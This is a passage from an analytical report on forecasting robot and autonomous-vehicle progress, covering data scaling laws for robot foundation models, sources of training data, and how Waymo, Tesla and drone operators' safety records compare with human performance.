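3. Gemma3 processes the written step, the subgoal images, the robot's joint positions and the views from up to four cameras, including several seconds of past frames.
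4. The action expert starts with random numbers and, guided by Gemma3's internal activity, refines them in five rounds into the next 50 movement commands. That is one second of movement on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the loop repeats with new camera images.

The robot can also run without subgoal images, but they improved results on unusual instructions and on an unfamiliar robot.

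Developers often train only on good demonstrations, because a policy trained on mistakes will imitate them. Physical Intelligence kept the bad attempts too, and labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and the points where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

Ai and colleagues sorted their T-shirt folding data by quality and speed, then trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of it, with and without these labels. Adding the poorer data could make the robot worse when the model was trained without labels, but the robot kept improving when labels were included. The value of an extra hour of data therefore depends on the training method, and a scaling law fitted to one method may not hold for another.

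The most impressive transfer result is in shirt folding on two large industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had collected folding data on smaller, lighter robots but none on these arms. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators. The operators had plenty of experience with the smaller robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. They would presumably improve with practice, so π0.7 matched their first attempts rather than skilled use of the arms. In general, Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

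It isn't always clear which tasks are unseen. Physical Intelligence's main example of a new task was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), says that the robot did only part of the job when given a single instruction, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team then used those spoken steps to train the planning model, and the robot could do the task without coaching. A search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus clips from DROID, a public dataset. The company called all of these examples "quite different" from the test.

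The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this description. The DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task with a different object. Physical Intelligence concedes that with such a large dataset nobody can be certain what is new, but argues that generalization means recombining familiar pieces.

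The Decoder's objection weakens the claim that the task was new, but it doesn't make the result trivial, because the clip showed a different robot and object. The bigger problem for a forecaster is that larger datasets contain more near matches to the test tasks, so a rising success rate on "unseen" tasks could partly mean that fewer of them are really unseen.

### Models that predict video before acting

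A VLA learns to output movements, so its training data must include the movement that went with each image. World action models, such as GR00T 2, also learn to predict the next frames of video. This lets them learn from ordinary video with no record of how the hands moved, because the video itself contains the frames they learn to predict. π0.7 is partway between the two designs, with a separate model that predicts still images and a policy that uses them as hints.

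Dyna Robotics (2026) took the video approach with DYNA-2, which it announced in August. The model predicts the next video frames and the next movements together. Its pretraining, the general training before a model is adapted to particular tasks, used over 1 million hours of first-person human video and no robot data. At one customer's site, DYNA-2 had a pass rate of 87%, compared with 46% for DYNA-1, the company's earlier VLA. Dyna says it matched the data and training steps when comparing the two. If so, the result favours video prediction, but the company doesn't report the number of trials and was comparing a new product with its predecessor.

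### Four sources of data

Teleoperation is the most direct source of training data because it records the robot's own movements. It is also the slowest to expand, because a robot can record at most 24 hours of data a day, as Sartor and Thompson point out in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024).

The start-up Generalist collects training data without using a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes its "data hands", wearable pincers that record fine movements and images as people do manual work. Generalist argues that this also captures faster, more fluid movements than teleoperation, because teleoperators can't feel what the robot touches, have a poor view and have to cope with delay.

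Recording first-person video takes only a head-mounted camera, but a VLA can't use the video until software has estimated the person's movements. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nvidia, tracked 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The estimates are noisy but useful. When the researchers used only wrist movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

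| Source | Largest amount disclosed | Main cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 2.5 million recorded attempts, as of 2024 | A robot and an operator for every hour | Speed and a sense of touch |
| Wearable or hand-held grippers | Over 500,000 hours | People's time and a cheap device | The robot's own arms and motors |
| First-person human video | Over 1 million hours | People's time and a camera | Contact forces and exact finger positions |
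| Simulation | No fixed limit | Compute and building the scenes | Realistic friction, contact and soft materials |

Simulation works best for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it controlled real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the complexity of the real world.

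Their colleague Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, extended this argument to every substitute for real robot data in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. He compares these substitutes to a spork, which does the jobs of both a spoon and a fork, but neither well. Levine argues that they help only with behaviour that carries over directly from the person or simulator to the robot. A more capable model is also better at distinguishing substitute data from real robot data, he argues, so it may learn separate skills from each. He would use human video and simulation to supplement robot data, not replace it.

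Generalist's reply is GEN-1, which was pretrained without robot data and then needed about one hour of robot data to learn each task. EgoScale supports both sides. It added a stage between pretraining and the final task, using 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data recorded with matching cameras. Without this stage, the robot failed to learn new tasks from a single robot demonstration. Real robot data were therefore necessary, as Levine would expect, but four hours is very little next to 20,000 hours of human video. Generalist and Physical Intelligence both have a commercial interest in their answers, though Physical Intelligence has moved some way towards Generalist's position by including human video in π0.7's training.

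### What a power law implies

Scaling laws for robots usually have the form

failure rate = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the amount of data, A reflects how hard the task is and E is the failure rate that remains however much data there is. The exponent α sets the speed of improvement. If E is close to zero, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. The examples below include averages from Sartor and Thompson.

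| Exponent | Where it comes from | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Average for tasks in the training data | 6 times |
| 0.30 | Illustration | 10 times |
| 0.28 | Average of all data experiments | 12 times |
| 0.16 | Average for unseen tasks | about 90 times |
| 0.10 | Illustration | about 1,000 times |

The same formula gives a date if the supply of data grows steadily. When data double every T months, failures halve every T/α months. If data double every six months, failures halve every 20 months when the exponent α is 0.3, and every five years when it is 0.1.

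Sartor and Thompson screened 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute and reported a success rate. Only 13% of the papers had such an experiment. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment with at least three data points, then averaged the exponents, getting 0.28 for data, 0.25 for model size and 0.14 for compute. All the compute results came from a single paper.

Halving a robot's failures takes 24 times as much data, according to one study, though the study describes this as doubling performance. A robot that already succeeds 67% of the time, the average of the best results in the study's sample, can't double its success rate. The estimate uses the median exponent of 0.22 instead of the mean.

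The fits are also weaker than they look. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass almost exactly through three data points whether or not the law is true, and many experiments had no more than three. The typical experiment also covered only a tenfold range of data, but at the average exponent, halving failures requires a larger increase than that. Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which excluded experiments where more data made performance worse and those where failures fell unusually fast. The exponents are reasonable starting points, but forecasts need a wide range around them.

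Tasks that need high precision are a special problem. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) confirms the power law on three tasks, including inserting a peg, and adds a second law for how the data requirement grows as the task gets more exact:

log N = a + b/(P − c)

Here N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the permitted error, and a, b and c are fitted constants. As P approaches c, N goes to infinity. Suppose a is zero and a robot needs 100 demonstrations when the permitted error is 4 millimetres above c. At 2 millimetres above c it needs 10,000, and at 1 millimetre it needs 100 million. The study's demonstrations came from scripts and a trained policy instead of people, so the constants won't carry over to other robots. But the curve's shape is a reason not to use an exponent from box packing, which permits larger errors, to predict when robots will assemble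 watches.

The variety of the training data may be a better quantity to project from than hours. Sartor and Thompson cite a study by Lin and colleagues that varied the number of different objects and places in the training data. Failures fell as a power law with exponents from 0.45 to 0.84, so halving them took only two to five times as many objects or places. Zheng and colleagues summarise the same line of research as showing that more demonstrations in the same settings soon stop helping. When Physical Intelligence removed the most varied 20% of its data, performance on unseen tasks fell much more than when it removed a random 20%. A million hours in one factory would probably be less useful than 100,000 hours spread over thousands of homes.

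### Results from companies

Lin and colleagues' study went through peer review for the machine learning conference ICLR. Sartor and Thompson's analysis and EgoScale both circulated as preprints, which describe their methods in enough detail for others to criticise. The figures for GEN-0, GEN-1, DYNA-2 and ACT-2 are the companies' own.

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then adapted each to the same 16 sets of tasks. As pretraining data increased, the error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law. Success rates on real robots also rose, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were running. Generalist doesn't give the exponent in its text,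 so the law is hard to use outside the company.

Model size mattered as well. Generalist's models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have concluded that more data didn't help.

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which it pretrained on over half a million hours of data. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model with no pretraining.

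The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because the other conditions were similar. The rise from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence about the effect of data. Failures fell by a factor of 36 while the dataset nearly doubled. If data had caused all of that improvement, the exponent would be about 5.8, roughly 20 times Sartor and Thompson's average. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes, and Generalist lists several, including reinforcement learning and new methods for running the model. It also says that some tasks didn't reach 99%, so the average describes tasks that went well.

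GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, which supports a success rate above 99.8%, but its run of 86 folded T-shirts supports only a rate above about 96.6%. Both figures assume that the company didn't pick its best run.

Dyna Robotics claims that DYNA-2 demonstrates the first scaling law from human data to robots, although EgoScale had reported one six months earlier. On precise manufacturing tasks, the success rate rose from 20% to between 80% and 90% as Dyna increased the pretraining data and kept later training the same. This isolates the effect of data better than the GEN-1 results do. But Dyna doesn't report how much data it used for each result, so outsiders can't calculate the scaling exponent.

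Sunday, a home robot company, reports a 99.1% success rate for its model ACT-2 across nine types of garment. That would be well above the 75% that Physical Intelligence reported on harder items such as jeans, but each company set its own test. There are also no earlier results on Sunday's test to project from.

### Prediction error and completed tasks

The scaling laws from GEN-0 and EgoScale forecast a model's error in predicting recorded movements, which a computer can measure without running a robot. The forecaster cares about how many tasks the robot completes, and the scaling laws don't forecast this, because a model can predict movements more accurately without completing more tasks.

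The model with the lowest prediction error isn't always the best one to build on, partly for a mathematical reason. If people go left around a cup half the time and right the other half, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is straight ahead, into the cup. Generalist therefore also measures how closely a model's range of predictions matches the movements people actually make. It found that models with low error and a close match tend to do best after ordinary fine-tuning, while models with high error but a close match may be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

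EgoScale has the clearest data on both quantities. Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They adapted each to five tasks that require skilled fingers, such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid with a syringe. The prediction error L followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

almost perfectly. The paper defines D in hours, but that would make the error negative from about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours. Even then it reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the law has to break down before that point. Dyna Robotics is already aiming for 10 million.

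Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 over the same range. The score gives credit for partial progress, so it isn't a success rate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prediction error is a good guide to a robot's performance. That seems plausible within their set-up, but the evidence comes from five models that differ only in the amount of data. Both measures improved as data increased, so they were bound to correlate. A harder test would be whether prediction error can also rank models with different designs.

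EgoScale also shows how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when task completion will reach 0.95. Two curves that pass through the same two endpoints give very different answers:

| Assumption | Data needed for a score of 0.95 | Time to collect at 10,000 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of data | about 115,000 hours | 10 weeks |
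| The unfinished part of the task shrinks as a power law (exponent 0.29) | about 8 million hours | 15 years |

The power law is safer near the top of the scale, because a score that rises by a fixed amount per doubling eventually exceeds the maximum of 1. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond their data.

### Gains on unseen tasks

In Sartor and Thompson's averages, the exponent for unseen tasks is less than half that for tasks in the training data. When they removed poorly fitting curves, leaving only 18 experiments, the exponent for unseen tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.22. Halving failures would then take about 25 times as much data, rather than about 90 times. π0.7's lower success rates on unseen tasks also suggest a penalty for unfamiliar tasks, but its size is very uncertain.

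Levine is more optimistic. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes him as saying that, once a model starts recombining what it has learned, capabilities go up "more than linearly with the amount of data". This can be true even if success rates improve slowly. A robot that can apply 20 skills to 50 objects can attempt 1,000 tasks, and doubling both numbers gives 4,000, even if the robot fails as often as before on each one. Ai and colleagues show that more data and more variety help, but they don't fit a curve that would test Levine's claim. A forecast should specify whether it is about the number of tasks a robot can attempt or how reliably it does each one.

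More data alone looks insufficient to make robots reliable. A robot that succeeds at 80% of attempts on unseen tasks, the top of π0.7's range, would have to fail one-twentieth as often to reach 99%. If the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of data, that takes about 22,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.3, and more than 100 million times as much at 0.16.

Developers get around this by adding a little data for each new task. It is therefore useful to project how much robot data a model needs to reach a fixed success rate on a task it hasn't practised. That amount appears to be falling quickly. Generalist says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. In EgoScale, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones led to 88% success at folding a shirt, but only 55% at unscrewing bottles. In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models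 are One-Shot Learners* reported that a newer model can pick up a task from a single example with no further training, but only if the task is simple and short.

### How much data and compute developers can add

The largest disclosed dataset grew from 270,000 hours at Generalist in November 2025 to over 1 million at Dyna Robotics in August 2026, doubling about every five months. If that growth continued, failures would halve about every 16 months with an exponent of 0.3, or about every two and a half years with an exponent of 0.16. The trend is uncertain, though, because it combines two companies and two kinds of data, and an hour of video is probably less useful for training a robot than an hour from a wearable gripper.

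Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit. If a recorded hour costs $20 (an assumption, mostly for the person's time), 10 million hours would cost $200 million and take 5,000 people about a year of full-time work. A well-funded company could pay for that, but the next tenfold increase would cost $2 billion. At a steady 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need almost nine years to go from 500,000 hours to 5 million. A projection of regular doublings therefore depends on companies increasing their collection rate just as fast, or finding large amounts of suitable existing video.

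Robot developers have more room to increase compute, and could do so many times over with existing chips and methods. EgoScale's pretraining used 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, a full month of training would take about 7 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, roughly 30 times as much, and the largest language models since then have used more.

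It is unclear how much this would help. Using Sartor and Thompson's average exponent for compute, 30 times as much compute would cut failures by about 38%. But that exponent comes from training runs of at most about 10^19 operations, tens of thousands of times smaller than the EgoScale estimate. It also describes the effect of increasing compute alone, whereas a developer would normally use the extra compute to train a larger model on more data.

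A robot's need to react quickly also limits model size. π0.7's training prepares it for delays of up to 240 milliseconds between seeing and acting. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would struggle to meet that limit on a computer that fits inside a robot. Developers can split the work, as Physical Intelligence does by running the planning and image models separately from the model that moves the arms. Larger models can then improve the planning without slowing the movements, but the model that moves the arms has to stay small until on-board chips get faster.

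## Tracking self-driving cars and drones by their operating records

Self-driving cars have a much longer public record than robots that handle objects. American regulators require companies to report crashes and some test results, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. These records let forecasters see how a system performs over millions of miles of ordinary driving, but the common measures count different things, and the weakest measure is the one with the longest history.

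### From disengagements to driverless miles

A disengagement happens when the safety driver of a test car takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies to report disengagements every year since 2014. In the year to November 2025, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state. The number of disengagements depends heavily on the driver and the company. A nervous driver who takes over early makes a system look worse than a driver who waits, and a company can improve its figure by testing on wide suburban roads.

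Miles between interventions turns the count into a rate, but the rate still depends on which routes are driven. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that city roads made up 42% of the miles driven with Tesla's supervised system in its October report, up from 36% in November 2025. Suppose the system needs help every 100 miles in cities and every 1,000 miles on highways. Even with no change in the software, that shift would cut the average from about 236 miles between interventions to 209. METR's doubling time for Tesla's system, which relies on records that owners contribute, could be distorted in the same way.

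Crash rates are better evidence because companies have less freedom to decide what counts. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators to report even minor crashes of automated vehicles. Until a rule change in 2025, a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot could count as a crash, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

When a safety driver is on board, the crash rate reflects the performance of both the car and the driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that supervised test cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers. Among cars without safety drivers, those of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, crashed more often than Waymo's.

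Miles with no driver or safety monitor in the vehicle are the strongest basis for a forecast. A large total shows that a company can operate without someone on board to prevent mistakes. The most informative figure is the crash rate for those miles alone, because the total doesn't measure how well the cars drive.

Even driverless cars may have human help. Waymo's remote staff give a car extra information in ambiguous situations. Tesla's remote staff can drive the car themselves, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while remote staff were driving, one into a metal fence and one into a construction barricade. Both cars also had a safety monitor. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, partly because so many of them sent requests for remote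 confirmation at once. The number of remote requests per thousand miles would measure this dependence better than a crash rate does.

Companies also label remote help differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the federal crash file Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes listed with no operator in the 2021–2024 file, 455 are Waymo's.

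### How the comparison with human drivers works

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers, which it builds in four steps:

1. It counts its own cars in crashes with a given outcome, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, whoever was at fault, and divides by its driverless miles.
2. It counts the passenger vehicles that people crashed in the same counties, leaving out freeways, and divides by the miles that people drove there.
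3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure, because NHTSA estimates that police never receive a report of 32% of them.

The results below cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
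| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The method has passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, but its results depend on how crashes are counted. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would understate the human rate by about 40%. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes would have a smaller effect. It would lower the human injury rate to about 2.6 and shrink Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%.

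The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the automated-vehicle data. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them. Collision Repair Mag reports that this left 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, though with a count of only 64, chance variation means the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

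Deciding which crashes to keep adds more uncertainty than that. Operators write the descriptions, and Jang found that they often leave out relevant facts. He had a language model apply a similar test, and it rejected 46% of the crashes in which the operator had named a police agency elsewhere in the filing, because the description didn't mention the police. Police were involved in about 16% of the crashes the IIHS study rejected, according to a figure Jang quotes from the study. If all of those belonged in the count, and Waymo's share of them was typical, Waymo's advantage would fall from 68% to about 50%. That figure is probably too low, since police can attend a crash without filing a report.

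Results also vary by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. In Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate in the study, that distance would produce about two crashes, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

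Injury figures for driverless cars are hard to compare with those for human drivers because a crash with nobody in the car has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In Jang's data, 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside raises the share to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Forecasters therefore have good reason to use the airbag figure.

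Insurance claims are a further check because they include many crashes that are never reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

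Waymo's remaining crashes suggest a limit to further improvement. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the benchmark predicts. But they were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half the number expected, and these now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. In Jang's data, other drivers hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead. Better software can avoid some of these crashes, for instance by braking less abruptly, but a forecaster shouldn't expect the rate to keep falling towards zero while people drive most of the other cars.

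### Where the main operators stand

Waymo announced its first million driverless miles in early 2023 and had driven about 170 million by the end of 2025. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million up to the end of March. With the June total, these figures imply about 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, or just under 4 million a week, with little sign of growth. But the totals cover only five urban areas, and Waymo has expanded elsewhere. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September. In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week, which Hubbard calls a record after a sluggish summer.

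Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. Its count of driverless miles starts on January 22, 2026. The total was 380,000 in late July, 1 million in early September and 3.1 million by October 18, about two-thirds of them in Austin. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes the safety report that announced the last figure. Tesla claims that its driverless cars injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

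Some of these three zeros are stronger evidence than others. If Tesla's cars were as safe as human drivers, the chance of no airbag crashes would be e^−4.1, or about 2%, so that zero is real evidence that they are safer, provided Tesla's benchmark is sound. For pedestrians and cyclists the chance would be 59%, so that zero is almost no evidence. Tesla's injury figure includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made contact first, so it leaves out a case in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo includes crashes like this, so the two companies' injury figures aren't directly comparable.

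Tesla's critics have made the opposite mistake by comparing all its crashes, including minor ones, with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, divides about 500,000 early miles by nine crashes and gets one crash per 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. If 22% of Tesla's nine crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS study, about two would remain, or one per 250,000 miles. That is close to the human rate in the IIHS study, which covers city driving. Two crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, and these cars still had safety monitors, but the data don't support the claim that they were nearly ten times as dangerous as human drivers.

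Some failures barely show in crash rates. A recall can reveal a serious weakness long before it causes enough crashes to change the average crash rate, and for a robotaxi it usually means a software update rather than a garage visit. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because they could drive into chains and gates. In December 2025 it issued another software recall after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, after slowing from about 17 mph to under 6. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA has been looking into reports of Tesla robotaxis speeding near schools, although none of these incidents led to a collision.

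Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, had reached a similar scale to Waymo's by late 2025. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of that year and a peak of more than 250,000 a week in October. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide were also running driverless taxis, Pony.ai in China's largest cities and WeRide in both China and Abu Dhabi. These ride counts are good evidence of deployment. But China has no public crash data comparable to NHTSA's, so outsiders can't check whether the cars crash less often than human drivers in Wuhan or Beijing.

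### Showing a lower rate of fatal crashes

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report a separate result for fatal crashes. The shortcut for a robot with no failures also works here, with miles in place of attempts. If human drivers have λ fatal crashes per mile, a fleet must drive about 3/λ miles without one to show a lower rate at 95% confidence.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If we take 1.3 as a rough estimate of the fatal crash rate, a fleet would have to drive about 230 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower. Waymo has driven further than that, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. Regardless of fault, one fatal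 crash raises the required distance to 365 million miles, and two raise it to about 480 million.

The distance a company should plan for depends on how much safer its cars really are, since safer cars have fewer fatal crashes. The table gives the miles needed for at least an 80% chance of showing a lower rate at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that Waymo continues from 271 million miles at 4 million a week.

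| True rate of fatal crashes | Miles needed | Further time for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 80% below the human rate | 480 million | 1 year |
| 50% below | 1.5 billion | 6 years |
| 20% below | 11 billion | about 50 years |

The American average includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's record covers city streets. If the human rate on comparable roads were half the average, every distance in the table would double. A proper test would also count vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, so by the time it has driven 1.5 billion miles, most of the evidence will come from software it no longer uses.

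Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence about safety sooner. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58, a 95% reduction that is far too large to be chance. When Waymo simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both results make it likely that the software reduces deaths, though the second depends on the accuracy of the company's own simulation.

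### What earlier forecasts got wrong

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly given dates that were years too early. In 2016 he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human intervention by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In 2025 he told investors that Tesla's robotaxi service would reach half the American population by the end of that year, but by then it operated only in Austin, with safety monitors, and in the Bay Area, with human drivers. Analysts were also too optimistic. In early 2026, the analyst Dan Ives wrote that Tesla expected to be in half of all states by the end of the year. In late October, Tesla's driverless service covered six cities in Texas and Florida.

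Waymo was further ahead technically but still overestimated how quickly it would grow. In 2018 it planned to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which it estimated could provide about a million trips a day within a few years. In September 2026 it provided about 51,000 trips a day in California, its largest market. Its public service in Phoenix began five years after its 2015 ride, and it took another six years to reach 14 cities.

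Treating the 2015 ride as a sign that general service was close was a mistake, though it sounded reasonable. A service has to cope with rare events on thousands of routes, not just handle one route on one day. The company also has to keep mapping or testing new areas, satisfying regulators, arranging remote support and maintaining the cars, even after the driving software is working.

Extrapolating the growth of an existing service also failed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* noted that Waymo's weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, and projected 1 million by early 2026. But when Waymo announced a new funding round in February 2026, it reported about 400,000 rides a week, which meant a doubling time of more than a year since April 2025. The earlier growth started from a very small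 fleet, and adding the next 150,000 rides a week took far more cars than adding the first 10,000.

Other companies won't necessarily take eleven years, as Waymo did. Tesla went from monitored rides to driverless ones in about seven months, then reached six cities in about six more months. Later entrants benefit from better hardware, better training methods and regulators who have seen driverless cars before. But Tesla had driven only about 1% as many driverless miles as Waymo, so its faster expansion is little evidence yet of reliability. A forecast should give separate dates for the first driverless trip, the first public service and a service in, say, 20 cities, with a wider range for each later stage.

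### Drones in races and on deliveries

Drone racing allows a direct comparison between people and machines because both fly the same course. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, by Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023), described the first win by an autonomous drone over human champions. Their system, Swift, flew a small quadcopter through seven gates on a 75-metre indoor lap. One neural network found the gates in the camera image, and software combined their positions with motion sensor readings to estimate where the drone was. A second network turned that estimate into flight commands.

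The researchers trained the second network by reinforcement learning in simulation, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer. They then recorded a few real flights, measured how they differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained the network again. This closed much of the gap between simulation and reality with little extra work. The method works well in racing, where the course is fixed and the drone touches nothing.

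Swift raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the course. It won 15 of 25 races, and its best time for three laps, about 17.5 seconds, was half a second faster than the best human time. The time is stronger evidence than the wins, since 15 wins in 25 races is compatible with a true win rate from about 41% to 77%. Swift lost two races because it was slower and eight because it hit a gate or the other drone. It had not been trained to recover from collisions.

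In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single forward-facing camera beat three former league champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers had set up the course, whereas Swift had raced in its developers' own laboratory conditions. The course was still marked and had no bystanders, wind or unexpected power lines, so the win doesn't show that a drone could cross an unfamiliar city at the same speed.

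For delivery drones, the equivalent of driverless miles is flights without a pilot steering, and the main questions are again about routes, remote staff and software. Zipline, an American company that began by delivering blood in Rwanda, announced its millionth commercial delivery in 2024. The company reported this number itself, but it is good evidence that autonomous navigation works routinely on surveyed routes between known points. It is harder to use in a safety comparison than Waymo's mileage because no human pilots make the same deliveries.

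Amazon's drones show why a long operating record doesn't fully predict performance after a software update. In December 2024, two of them crashed at a test site in Oregon after an update made their distance sensors more sensitive to rain. The software wrongly registered a landing and cut their motors in the air. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona. A forecaster who pooled all earlier flights would have assigned a low probability to either pair of crashes, and would have been wrong to treat the two crashes in each pair as independent.

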